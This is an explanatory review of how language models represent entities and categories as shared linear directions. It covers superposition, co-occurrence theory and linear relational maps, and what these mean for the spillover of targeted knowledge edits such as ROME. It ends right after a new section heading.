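# Shared semantic directions in language models and what they mean for targeted edits

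## Directions, neurons and edits

Large language models are neural networks that learn to predict how a text continues. A model's output about a band or a city depends on its weights, the numbers set during training, and on the vectors (long lists of numbers) it computes as it processes a text, not on a stored table of facts. Researchers have found that many properties correspond to directions in the space of these vectors. The further a vector points along a direction, the more strongly the property is present. Entities of one kind, such as musical groups or religions, often share a direction for that kind, called a category direction. The vectors for the Beatles and the Rolling Stones are then partly the same, so an edit meant to change a fact about one band will also affect the other if it changes the shared part. This is called entanglement, in which changing the representation of one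 entity or attribute also changes another.

### What happens to a name inside the model

A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "The Beatles" may take two tokens or three. Each token starts with a vector of its own, and a stack of layers then revises it. A layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, while the MLP, or feed-forward layer, processes each token's vector separately. Neither part replaces the vector. Both add to it, as Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) write out in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*:

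vector after the layer = vector before the layer + attention output + MLP output

This running total is the residual stream. The model predicts the next token from its final value.

For a fact about a named subject, the last token of the name matters most. Meng and colleagues showed this in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, using 1,000 factual statements such as "The Space Needle is in downtown Seattle". They added random noise to the subject, which cut the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average, and then restored clean vectors one at a time. Restoring the vector at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. So "the vector for the Beatles" can mean the residual stream at the last token of the name, somewhere in the middle layers.

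An MLP layer consists of two matrices with a nonlinear step between them. Each neuron corresponds to one row of the first matrix, which sets the input pattern the neuron responds to, and one column of the second, a fixed vector that the neuron adds to the residual stream in proportion to its activity. Meng and colleagues treat the second matrix as a lookup table. Its input, the key vector, is the list of all the neuron activities that a subject's name produces. Its output, the value vector, contains the information the layer supplies about that subject. In this view, a fact isn't tied to a single neuron, because the key and value are both spread over the whole layer.

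### The linear representation hypothesis

The idea that properties are directions is called the linear representation hypothesis. It goes back to word vectors, where the vector from "man" to "woman" is roughly the same as the vector from "king" to "queen". The best-known wording comes from a 2022 paper on toy networks by Elhage and colleagues: "Neural networks represent input features as directions in activation space." A feature is any property of the input that one might want to read off or change. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) states the hypothesis as the claim that a hidden vector is the sum of the vectors for all the concepts it encodes.

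For the two bands the sum looks like this:

the Beatles = musical group + British + rock + remainder (Beatles)

the Rolling Stones = musical group + British + rock + remainder (Stones)

"Musical group" is the category, "British" and "rock" are these bands' values for the attributes country and genre, and the remainder is whatever identifies the band. Subtracting one line from the other leaves only the difference between the remainders. If all the components had equal length and were at right angles to each other, the cosine similarity of the two vectors (1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles) would be 3/4. The Beatles' similarity to the Beach Boys, an American rock group, would be 1/2, and to the Miles Davis Quintet, an American jazz group, 1/4.

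This is a simplification, though there is evidence for something like it. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained sparse autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that approximates a vector as a weighted sum of a few directions from a long learned list. The longest list had 34 million entries, some of them for famous people, countries and cities. On average, fewer than 300 were active on a token, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the model's vectors, leaving up to 35% unexplained.

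Not all features are directions. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) separate a strong version of the hypothesis, that every feature is a direction, from a weak version, that some are. The strong version is false, since transformers arrange the days of the week in a circle, for example. The weak version is nearly impossible to refute, because any feature that isn't a direction can be treated as an exception. Lee and colleagues prefer claims that specify one feature, one model, one location in the model and one dataset. These details can change the result. In a network trained on Othello games, linear probes (simple classifiers that read a property off a vector) told black discs from white with only 62–75% accuracy, but told the current player's discs from the opponent's with 99%.

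Lee and colleagues also point out that a successful probe shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it. Testing that requires an activation intervention, in which researchers change the vector during a run, without changing the weights, and check whether the output changes to match.

### Neurons and superposition

Directions need not line up with individual neurons. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they help represent several distinct concepts. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that this can happen even when the concepts' directions don't overlap. Suppose a layer of two neurons stores "musical group" on one neuron and "British" on the other. If both directions are rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both properties, but the directions are still at right angles and no information is lost. Someone could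 still change "musical group" without changing "British", but they would have to adjust both neurons.

Superposition, by contrast, occurs when a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A space can hold only as many mutually perpendicular directions as it has dimensions, so some features must overlap, and reading one of them picks up traces of others. Shi and colleagues call this interference. For example, if three features have directions 120 degrees apart in a plane, each pair has an overlap of −1/2. If only the second feature is on, a plain readout of the first returns −1/2 when it should return 0. A ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, removes this error as long as only one feature is on at a time. If all three are equally on, their vectors cancel and no decoder can recover the features.

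The arrangement is therefore useful for features that rarely occur together, as is the case for most properties of text. Few sentences, for example, are about both musical groups and tax law. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, a 2026 theoretical paper, concludes that the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, even if a linear readout must be able to recover each feature.

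### Four sources of overlap

Two entities can have overlapping vectors for different reasons, and the size of the overlap is not enough to determine which reason applies.

| Source of overlap | Example | What the two have in common |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shared category | the Beatles and the Miles Davis Quintet | both are musical groups |
| Shared value | the Beatles and Agatha Christie | both are British |
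| Similar names | Asia the band and Asia the continent | the wording |
| Crowding (superposition) | the Beatles and table salt | nothing, but directions must share the space |

Only the shared category and the shared value reflect meaning. Everything below keeps the four apart, which published work does not always do.

In *Knowledge in Superposition* (2024), Hu, Cao and colleagues took 128 subjects from an editing dataset and computed, for every pair, a coefficient for how far an edit to one subject carries over to the other (0 for not at all, 1 for completely). Most pairs scored near 0, with a long tail of larger values. In the first layer of four models, the poet Vladimir Mayakovsky and the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky scored above 0.95. An edit there that changed one man's native language to French would also change the other's. "Windows 8.1" and "Mac OS X 10.1" reached 1.00 in GPT-J, a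 model with 6 billion parameters.

Hu and colleagues attribute all of this to superposition and suggest that the high-scoring pairs are closely related in content. Crowding alone can hardly produce such values, since random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.016. Related content probably doesn't fully explain them either. The two Vladimirs share a category and a native language, but also a first name and the end of a surname, and the two operating systems both end in ".1". In the first layer, the representation of a name's last token contains little information from earlier tokens, so the common ending may account for much of the match. Hu and colleagues also found that overlap decreased as models grew, while certain pairs kept a high overlap across models with different designs and training texts. That is roughly what one would expect if crowding eases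 with size but the effects of related content and shared endings do not.

Similar wording also causes problems outside the model's own vectors. *Knowledge Editing for Multi-Hop Question Answering Using Semantic Analysis* (2025) describes a system that looks up stored edits by comparing text embeddings, and reports difficulty separating names such as John Adams and John Hamm. This is a retrieval fault, so it gives little evidence of how a language model represents the two men.

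### Editing a fact and scoring the edit

Knowledge editing changes particular facts that a model states, without retraining the model. *A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2024) defines the goal strictly. The edited model must answer differently on the chosen fact and exactly as before on every other fact. Some methods leave the weights unchanged and, for instance, put the new fact in the prompt. Others are weight edits, such as ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) by Meng and colleagues, which uses a closed-form formula to write a new key–value pair into a single MLP layer.

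To test such edits Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 records. Each record replaces a true fact with a false one, to which the unedited model usually gives a low probability, so that a success is likely to be the edit's doing. Say that the edit turns the Beatles from a rock band into a jazz band. Three scores then apply:

- Efficacy is the share of edits after which the new answer (jazz) is more probable than the old one (rock) on the prompt that the edit used.
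- Generality makes the same comparison on paraphrases of that prompt.
- Specificity is the share of prompts about related entities on which the old answer still beats the new one.

These remain the standard measures. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) uses the same three comparisons. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) use comparisons with the same names in *Orthogonal Representation Editing*, though the definitions may differ. They found that batches of edits on the template "The capital of X is Y" succeed less often than edits to unrelated facts.

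CounterFact measures specificity with neighbourhood prompts. For an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower out of Paris, Meng and colleagues query the public database Wikidata for other things in Paris, such as the Louvre or the Champs-Élysées, and check that the model still places them there. They chose these neighbours because their vectors should be close to the edited subject's, so the edit should be most likely to change the model's answers about them by mistake.

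Specificity scores depend heavily on which facts are tested. On zsRE, an older benchmark that tests specificity with randomly drawn facts, unedited GPT-2 XL scored 24.2 and versions edited by seven methods scored between 23.2 and 24.9, so none of the methods appeared to do damage. On CounterFact's neighbourhood prompts, the unedited model scored 78.1 and the edited versions scored between 5.5 and 75.4, with ROME highest. In one case, the edit was meant to change Pierre Curie's field to medicine. Two methods that train a second network to propose weight changes also caused the model to give medicine as the field of another physicist, Robert Millikan.

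Neighbourhood prompts cover only entities that share the old value. For the Beatles edit, they would include the Rolling Stones and other rock acts, but never a string quartet or a folk trio. Those groups also share the category direction, so a careless edit could push them towards jazz without affecting the score.

### When an edit ought to spread

An edit that makes the Beatles a jazz band should not change facts about the Rolling Stones, but some edits should change related facts. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) gives the example of the footballer Lionel Messi, whose league and country of residence may change if his team does. Similarly, moving Rome from Italy to France would change the Colosseum's country and the city's language, but the strict definition of editing, taken literally, forbids all such related changes.

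Changes of category are the clearest case, because a category implies so many properties. If an edit makes the cobra a kind of dog, the model should also output that cobras bark. *TAXI* (Powell, Gerych and Hartvigsen, 2024) tests 976 such edits with multiple-choice questions about the properties that follow from them. Its consistency score covers properties that should change with the category, and its invariance score covers properties that the old and new categories share. On Meta's open model Llama-2 7B, ROME reached a consistency of 0.43, and stating the new category in the prompt reached 0.47. Guessing would give roughly 0.25, and human volunteers scored 0.86. Invariance, where the correct answers stay the same after the edit, was much higher, at 0.76 for ROME and 0.91 for both the prompt and the volunteers.

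If an entity's vector is a sum of shared directions, an edit can change one entity and also carry over to what follows from the change. Replacing the "musical group" direction with "football club" in the vector for the Beatles changes only that entity, and whatever the model derives from the football-club direction can follow. Changing what an MLP layer returns for the musical-group direction affects every band at once. However, weight edits use the subject's key vector to select what to change. If the key for the Beatles contains a large part that all musical groups share, an edit aimed at the Beatles also changes what the layer returns for other bands.

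## Why related entities come to share directions, in theory

How much an edit to the Beatles affects other bands depends on how much the bands' vectors have in common. The simplest theory of why they have anything in common starts from the fact that words for related things appear near each other in text more often than chance would predict. For a simple enough model, researchers can use these statistics to calculate which vectors training will produce, and in those vectors the broadest categories have the most prominent directions.

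### From word counts to vectors

The theory concerns word2vec, a method from 2013 that gives each word a single vector and trains the vectors to predict which words appear close together. It has no layers and no attention, so a word's vector is the same in every sentence. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, solved a close approximation of word2vec exactly. They derived the final vectors from the statistics of the text and the training settings alone. The statistics enter through a matrix called M*, with a row and a column for every word:

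M*ᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)

Pᵢ is the frequency of word i, and Pᵢⱼ is the frequency with which i and j appear within a few words of each other. If two words appear together as often as chance predicts, Pᵢⱼ equals PᵢPⱼ and the entry is 0. The entry approaches 2 for words that appear together far more often than chance, and is −2 for words that never appear together. When the entry is near zero, it is roughly the logarithm of Pᵢⱼ/(PᵢPⱼ).

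The eigenvectors of M* supply the dimensions of the embedding. Each eigenvector assigns a number to every word, and its eigenvalue measures how much of the co-occurrence pattern it accounts for:

coordinate of word i on dimension k = (number for word i in eigenvector k) × √(eigenvalue k)

A model with d dimensions keeps the d eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. If d is large enough to include every eigenvector and no eigenvalue is negative, the dot product of any two word vectors equals their entry in M*.

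### Two assumptions and two theorems

Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, applied this to categories. They took their taxonomy from WordNet, a database of English that links each noun to more general ones (a bird is an animal, an animal is an organism). The distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them. Their first assumption is that, apart from noise, distance alone determines how often two words appear together relative to chance:

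Pᵢⱼ = PᵢPⱼ [C(distance between i and j) + noise]

Without the noise, every entry of M* is then some function f of the distance. The second assumption is that f is positive and always decreases with distance.

Both are claims about text, so Nava and Wyart checked them on a 2023 copy of the English Wikipedia, counting words as neighbours if they were at most 16 positions apart. The average entry of M* fell roughly exponentially with distance, and they fitted it with f(d) = 1.967·exp(−1.235d). The last column below shows each value converted to a frequency relative to chance.

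| Distance | Example | f(d) | Appear together, relative to chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | bird, bird | 1.967 | about 120 times as often |
| 1 | bird, animal | 0.572 | 1.80 times |
| 2 | bird, fish | 0.166 | 1.18 times |
| 3 | bird, plant | 0.048 | 1.05 times |
| 4 | bird, flower | 0.014 | 1.01 times |

The theorems apply to perfect binary trees, in which every word above the bottom level has exactly two words directly below it. By the first theorem, M* has two types of eigenvectors. A depth mode gives the same number to all words on one level of the tree. A split mode belongs to one branching point, and gives equal and opposite numbers to the two branches below that point and zero to every other word. The eigenvectors separate this way because swapping the two branches changes no distances, so M* cannot mix a pattern that changes sign under the swap with one that doesn't.

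The second theorem puts these modes in order. The largest eigenvalue belongs to a depth mode in which all words have the same sign. Let λ(h) be the largest eigenvalue among the split modes of a branching point with h levels below it. Then, in a tree with L levels below the root,

λ(L) ≥ λ(L−1) ≥ … ≥ λ(1)

Each split in the tree therefore comes before the splits below it. This is because the matrix that determines λ(h) is the upper-left corner of the one that determines λ(h+1), and enlarging a symmetric matrix can't reduce its largest eigenvalue.

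### A tree of seven words

Take "organism" as the root, "plant" and "animal" below it, "flower" and "tree" below "plant", and "bird" and "fish" below "animal". The split between bird and fish is the easier one to calculate. Its pattern is +1 for bird, −1 for fish and 0 for everything else. Multiplying M* by this pattern gives f(0) − f(2) for bird and the negative of that for fish. All the other words are equally far from bird and fish, so their entries cancel. The eigenvalue is

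f(0) − f(2) = 1.967 − 0.166 = 1.80

and the split between flower and tree has the same one.

The split between plants and animals involves two levels, so it combines two patterns. Pattern A contrasts the category words themselves, (animal − plant)/√2, and pattern B contrasts their members, (bird + fish − flower − tree)/2. M* mixes them as follows:

- A with A: f(0) − f(2) = 1.801
- A with B: √2 × [f(1) − f(3)] = 0.741
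- B with B: f(0) + f(2) − 2f(4) = 2.105

The eigenvalues of this two-by-two matrix are

1.953 ± √(0.152² + 0.741²) = 1.953 ± 0.756

or 2.71 and 1.20. The larger one belongs to the category direction proper, which has one sign for all three animal words and the other for all three plant words. It accounts for half as much again as the direction that separates bird from fish. Only the depth mode is larger, at 3.47, and that mode doesn't distinguish plants from animals at all.

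The factor is only 1.5 because the tree is tiny. Nava and Wyart extend their decomposition to trees with more branches, and the same arithmetic shows that the category direction's eigenvalue grows with the number of members. It is 4.38 with ten words each under "plant" and "animal", and 18.7 with a hundred under each. The eigenvalue for telling two siblings apart stays at 1.80. A category such as musical groups has thousands of members, so its direction should be among the strongest in the space if new members co-occur with old ones at the rate the curve gives.

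Sharing a category direction doesn't make any two members nearly identical. With all dimensions kept, the cosine similarity of bird and fish is f(2)/f(0), or about 0.08, far below the 3/4 that the simplified sum of equal components gave for the Beatles and the Rolling Stones. The category direction is prominent because many words each have a small component along it. But real embeddings have fewer dimensions than there are words, so they lose some of the finer distinctions. In an extreme case, a two-dimensional embedding of the seven words would keep only the depth mode and the plant–animal split, and bird and fish would have the same vector.

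### Values that cut across the taxonomy

Musical groups fit into a taxonomy, but "British" doesn't, since bands, novelists and foods can all be British. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (2025) covers this case with a model in which each word has a list of yes-or-no attributes that determine which words appear together. The resulting vectors are affine in the attributes, meaning that each is a constant plus one contribution per attribute. This is the sum of directions described earlier for the two bands. The sum is nearly exact only if each attribute has a weak effect on co-occurrence, the effects are about equally strong, and the embedding has at most one more dimension than there are attributes. With more dimensions, some eigenvectors encode products of attributes, such as "British and a band", which a sum of separate attribute directions can't express.

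Some of this carries over from word vectors to models that predict the next token. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) analyses a simplified version of the next-token training objective and finds that concepts again emerge as principal components of the training statistics.

### Tests on word vectors and on Gemma

To test the theory on real vocabulary, Nava and Wyart kept 11,735 nouns that had one clearly preferred meaning and were each a single token in Gemma 2B, a small open model from Google. They sampled trees of 15 words from WordNet, up to 5,000 for each root word. For every tree, they compared the leading eigenvectors predicted by the fitted curve with those of the actual vectors. Their score is 1 if the first k eigenvectors of each span the same space, and about k/15 if the two spaces are unrelated.

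The word2vec vectors scored well above a baseline with shuffled words, for the trees under "organism" and "cognition" and across all 21 root words with enough descendants. They also beat a stricter baseline that kept the same 15 vectors and shuffled only their positions in the tree. With seven-word trees, 144 roots qualified, and most still beat the stricter baseline. But Nava and Wyart computed these vectors directly from M*, so the result mainly shows that the pattern survives noise in the co-occurrence of individual pairs, and it isn't independent evidence that training produces the pattern.

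Gemma is a harder test because it was trained to predict about three trillion tokens of text, whereas the fitted curve comes from Wikipedia alone. Nava and Wyart used its unembedding vectors, the part of a transformer most like word2vec. There is one for each token in the vocabulary, and the model takes the dot product of each with the final residual stream to choose the next token. These vectors also scored well above the shuffled baseline, whether or not Nava and Wyart first whitened them (rescaled the space so that the vectors vary equally in all directions). In the organism tree, Gemma's second eigenvector separated plants from animals, and later eigenvectors made finer splits.

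### A functional account of the same structure

Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) offer a different argument in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*. They define the direction for "animal" by the effect of adding it to the model's final vector. Adding it must make animal words more probable without changing either the odds among narrower concepts or any concept that can vary independently, such as the output language. If it also made birds more likely relative to mammals, the direction would be a mixture of "animal" and "bird".

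The geometry follows in two steps. Since the odds among animal words can't change, every animal word must have the same dot product with the animal direction, and every other word must have a dot product of zero (after a suitable choice of origin). A cat is exactly as much an animal as a dog. Now take the difference between the vector for "bird" and the vector for "animal". Adding this difference shifts probability from other animals to birds. The animal direction must not cause any such shift, so the two are perpendicular:

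bird = animal + refinement, with the refinement at right angles to animal

"Mammal" has the same animal component with a different refinement. The two categories therefore overlap.

Park and colleagues tested this on Gemma-2B with 593 noun and 364 verb categories from WordNet. They estimated each category's vector from 70% of its words and checked the remaining 30%. The held-out words had projections onto the vector close to the expected value of 1, while random words had projections close to 0. When they assigned the unembedding vectors to words at random, the held-out words' projections also fell to about 0. LLaMA-3-8B gave similar results.

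They also calculated the effect of adding a category direction. Adding the direction from plant to animal raised the log-odds of an animal word over a plant word by 5.13 on average, which multiplies the odds by about 170. The log-odds of a reptile word over a mammal word changed by −0.06 on average, but the standard deviation was 1.22, so for many individual pairs of words the odds still changed by a factor of two or three. Even in the space where the theory fits best, then, replacing a broad category can change the relative odds of words within it.

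### How strong is the evidence for right angles?

Random directions in a large space are nearly perpendicular anyway. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes this the basis of an objection to the results of Park and colleagues. Whitening pushes the token vectors towards right angles with each other, and once they are there, any invented hierarchy passes the test. Suppose the tokens a, b and c have perpendicular vectors of length 1. Put all three into a meaningless group, and let a alone form a subgroup. If the group's vector is the average (a + b + c)/3, its dot product with the refinement is

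group · (a − group) = 1/3 − 3/9 = 0

The post reports the same geometry for categories made of random objects and for a model with random unembedding vectors. It also notes that joy and sadness come out nearly perpendicular, although they have opposite meanings.

Park replied that the joy and sadness plot contained no estimate of a joy vector, and that the two vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.22 if one estimates both. He agreed that the original experiments lacked baselines, and the later version of the paper has several. Swapping each category's parent for a randomly chosen one gives cosines far from zero, so high dimension alone does not explain the result. Shuffled vectors passed the test when every word in the narrower category was also in the broader one, as the objection implies. But when Park and colleagues drew a separate 70% sample for each category, which breaks the exact nesting,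 the shuffled vectors failed (cosines around −0.2) and the real ones still passed. I think this sufficiently answers the objection about hierarchy. However, the right angles disappear without whitening.

### Where the two accounts agree, and what would separate them

Both accounts imply that members of a category share a component and that finer distinctions are perpendicular to it. In the seven-word tree, the dot product of "animal" with "bird minus fish" is f(1) − f(1) = 0, as the functional definition requires. Nava and Wyart also ran Park and colleagues' test on artificial vectors built only from the fitted curve. The refinements were nearly perpendicular to their parent categories, with more scatter than in Gemma, and randomly chosen parents again gave clearly different values. Co-occurrence is therefore enough to produce the pattern, so finding it in a model is not evidence that the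 model has a special mechanism for hierarchies.

The two accounts are not strict rivals, because Park and colleagues derive what the geometry must be if clean concept directions exist, but leave open why training would create them. In the functional account, the right angles are exact and any departure is noise, whereas the co-occurrence model has small departures even without noise. If the departures in a trained model matched the predicted ones category by category, that would favour co-occurrence. Only the co-occurrence theory predicts that the eigenvectors are ordered from broad to fine.

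A more direct test would change the training text. Deleting every sentence that mentions two bands, to see whether their shared direction survives, probably wouldn't settle much, because the bands would still share words such as "album", "tour" and "drummer". In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) removed all sentences in which two months appear together, and the months kept their circular arrangement at moderate embedding dimension. They prove that such robustness arises when a hidden variable, here presumably the season, governs co-occurrence with many other words. A sharper experiment would invent some bands, give them the surrounding vocabulary of football clubs, and still require the model to treat them as bands. Co-occurrence theory predicts that the invented bands would lie near the clubs, whereas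 they should lie near the other bands if function shapes the geometry.

### How often a fact must appear

Linear structure doesn't form equally well for everything. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, compared factual relations such as a country's capital with how often the two halves of each fact appear together in the training text. For each relation they fitted a linear map from eight examples:

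answer vector ≈ W × subject vector + b

The subject vector comes from a middle layer and the answer vector from the last layer. The map's score is how often the model gave a different, chosen answer after the map was used to alter the subject's vector. For example, the chosen answer might be that Miles Davis plays the guitar instead of the trumpet.

This score correlated at 0.82 with the average number of times that subject and answer appeared together, more strongly than with the frequency of either the subject (0.66) or the answer (0.59) alone. Scores above 0.9 were typical once the average passed about 1,000 joint appearances in OLMo-7B, 2,000 in GPT-J and 4,000 in the smaller OLMo-1B. It made no difference how early in training a relation reached the threshold. In OLMo-7B, the relation between stars and their constellations averaged only about 21 joint appearances. The model answered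 84% of questions about this relation correctly when given a few examples, but the linear map worked only 44% of the time, so a model can recall a fact without storing it in a form that a single linear map captures.

Merullo and colleagues also used linear structure to estimate how often a term such as "The Beatles" occurs in the training text. They trained a regression on measures of how well the linear maps work, together with the model's accuracy and confidence on the facts. Its estimates for answer terms were within a factor of ten about 70% of the time. With accuracy and confidence alone, it did little better than guessing the average. These results are correlational, since the researchers did not alter the training text. The thresholds are also averages over whole relations, so they don't show whether any particular obscure band fits the linear pattern. Still, shared linear structure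 is most likely where facts are common, as they are for well-known bands.

### Single words and whole names

The theorems are about vectors for single words, whereas an edit to the Beatles acts on a middle layer, at the last token of the name. Nava and Wyart left out words without a clear single meaning, which would exclude bands such as Queen, and their theory doesn't cover how a transformer learns or uses context. When they fed words one at a time into Gemma 2B and Llama-3.2-1B and took vectors from the middle layers, they still found the predicted structure, but it was much weaker than in the unembedding vectors. Park and colleagues' whitening method works only for the final layer. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) notes that the method also can't handle names longer than one token, such as Babe Ruth, and instead looks for linear maps from entities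 to categories in the middle layers.

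## What measurements of trained models show

Researchers usually use a linear map, like the one Merullo and colleagues fitted, to measure how far whole names such as "the Beatles" share directions in a transformer's middle layers. If one map gives the right instrument for all musicians, their vectors must represent the instrument in a common form.

### One linear map per relation

These maps go back to Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023) and their paper *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*. They tested whether one formula per relation could stand in for the many nonlinear layers between a subject's vector and the model's answer:

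R(s) = βWs + b

Here s is the subject's vector, usually from an early or middle layer, and R(s) estimates the final vector. W is the average of the Jacobians for eight examples of the relation. Each Jacobian is a table of slopes, which are how much each number in the final vector changes when each number in s changes slightly. The constant b is the average difference between the actual final vector and the Jacobian times s. The slopes in W were too shallow, so W is multiplied by a fixed β, which was 2.25 for GPT-J.

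They scored each map in two ways. Faithfulness is how often the map gives the same next token as the full model for new subjects. Causality, which Merullo and colleagues later adopted as their score, runs the map in reverse to change the answer:

Δs = W†(o′ − o)

The vectors o and o′ are the final vectors for the current and the desired answer, and W† is an approximate inverse of W. An exact inverse would fail because W barely responds to most directions in s, so inverting it would greatly magnify them. W† therefore keeps only the directions W responds to most strongly. The edit succeeds if the desired answer becomes the model's top prediction.

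The dataset had 47 relations and more than 10,000 facts, and Hernandez and colleagues counted only facts that the model got right. For GPT-J, the scores included these:

| Relation | Distinct answers | Faithfulness | Causality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Country → capital | 24 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Object → broader class | 10 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| Personal name → religion | 5 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| Lead singer → band | 21 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
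| Musician → instrument | 6 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| Person → occupation | 31 | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| Company → chief executive | 287 | 0.06 | 0.31 |

The religion relation is one of the dataset's implicit biases, so it measures which religion GPT-J associates with a name, not a particular person's religion. Causality was higher than faithfulness for almost every relation. One likely reason is that an edit needs only the difference between two answers, so b and any error in it cancel out.

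Almost half of the relations had a faithfulness above 0.6. The maps were much less faithful when Hernandez and colleagues applied them to a name's initial vector, before any layer had processed it, so they don't simply rely on the wording of names. But GPT-J correctly named the chief executives of 69 companies, and no linear method reproduced more than 6% of those answers, whichever layer the vector came from. Maps also had low faithfulness for people's mothers (0.14) and fathers (0.07). The answers in these three relations are names of people, and Hernandez and colleagues suggest that there are too many possible answers for a model to encode them linearly in one layer.

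### Which relations are linear

Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues found that one can largely predict how well a linear map will work for a relation without looking at the relation (*Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, October 2026). They placed entities of one type, such as people, in the neutral prompt "{} is known for" and averaged the Jacobians. They applied this average, which they call an entity lens, to each person's vector to get a ranked list of tokens, then checked how high the model's answers to specific questions, such as the person's sport, ranked in it. Across 28 relations in OLMo-3-7B, this ranking had a correlation of 0.74 with the faithfulness of the linear maps. Controlling for the number of subjects per answer and the frequency of the answer tokens did not weaken the correlation.

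Rohweder and colleagues conclude that a relation is linear to the extent that the subject's vector already makes the answer prominent. They found only a correlation, which was weaker in the six other models they tested and lowest in GPT-J, at 0.43. In GPT-J and Qwen3 8B, passing the subject's vector directly to the model's output layer predicted faithfulness better than the lens did.

The rule also breaks down when a relation has very few or very many possible answers. Maps for a name's gender are faithful even though nobody is "known for" their gender, because there are only two answers. Maps for parents and chief executives do worse than the lens would predict, because nearly every subject has a different answer. Faithfulness correlated at only 0.46 with how often subject and answer appear together in the training text. Merullo and colleagues reported 0.82, but for success at changing answers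 and in other models, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

Some errors come from similar names. For the actor Barry Sobel, the lens's top five tokens included "Jewish", "Israel" and "Holocaust", which fit the Brazilian rabbi Henry Sobel. For the star rho01 Cnc, the lens produced "machining" and "manufacturing", because CNC is also the abbreviation for computer-controlled machine tools. Here the last few tokens of a name seem to determine which entity the model represents. The first token of an answer can also mislead. For 54 of 91 people, the model's answer about their university was just "University", which a map can reproduce without any information about the person.

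### What the maps pick up

*The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* (Christ, Csiszárik et al., 2025) tested whether the map for one relation works on others by applying the map for each of 47 relations to the subjects of every other relation. Most maps worked best on their own relation, but some also worked well on others, with several scores above 0.7. For example, the maps for the gender associated with an occupation, a university degree and a character trait overlapped. In a larger set of 79 relations, so did maps for the country of different things, such as foods and cities, and the paper concluded that the maps extract broad properties such as "country of X". Some of the overlap came from spelling rather than meaning, since the map for a word's first letter also worked for superlatives, probably because "brightest" starts with the same token as "bright".

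This redundancy made the maps easy to compress. Storing 47 separate matrices for GPT-J takes about 788 million numbers. Christ and colleagues replaced them with a jointly trained network of under a million numbers, which gave the right answers more often than maps estimated from eight examples each. On the larger set, such networks scored 0.42 on subjects absent from their training data, compared with 0.30 for always guessing the most common answer, so the compressed form generalises only a little.

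Rohweder and colleagues showed a shared value directly, using a version of their lens that subtracts the vectors of other entities, the reference set, before reading out the result. They applied it to 61 native French speakers. With eight references who were not French speakers, the token "French" had a median rank of 47. With eight French speakers as references, it fell to 665. Without the subtraction, the corresponding medians were 64 and 55. Subtracting one French speaker from another removes what they share, just as subtracting the Rolling Stones from the Beatles would remove "British" and "rock".

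Rohweder and colleagues also split each linear map into a constant part, which is the same for every subject, and a part that depends on the subject. The map for the capital gave the right city for 12 of 22 countries. It still gave 12 capitals when they replaced its subject part with the one from the map for the largest city, but none when they used the constant part alone. The constant part therefore seems to determine which attribute the map gives, while the subject part supplies information about the country that is useful for several attributes.

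*Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (2026) reached a similar overall conclusion with a different method, a probe that compares whole probability distributions over the next token. It found that models encode relations in a largely linear way, especially grammatical tense.

### From a map to a category vector

A map from bands to genres is not yet a direction for "rock". Chanin, Hunter and Camburu (2023), in *Identifying Linear Relational Concepts in Large Language Models*, obtained one by running the map backwards. To find the direction for "located in France", they took the vectors that the model computes for the answer "France", subtracted b, multiplied by W†, and averaged the results:

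v(France) = average of W†(o − b)

They then scaled v to length 1. To classify a city, they took the dot product of its vector with each country's direction and chose the largest. To change its country, they subtracted the old direction and added the new one at the last token of the name, in every layer:

new h = h + β‖h‖(v(new) − v(old))

Here ‖h‖ is the length of h, and β (not the β in the linear map) was 0.075 for Llama-2 7B. If the two directions are perpendicular, the change is about 11% of the vector's length. The edit counted as a success if the new answer became more probable than the old one, a weaker requirement than becoming the top prediction.

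On Llama-2 7B, these directions classified 81% of test cases correctly and changed 78% of answers. A support vector machine, a standard linear classifier, reached 73% and 69%. Averaging the vectors of all cities in a country reached 70% and 55%. An average includes everything the cities have in common, whether or not the model uses it to name the country.

### Five hierarchies in four models

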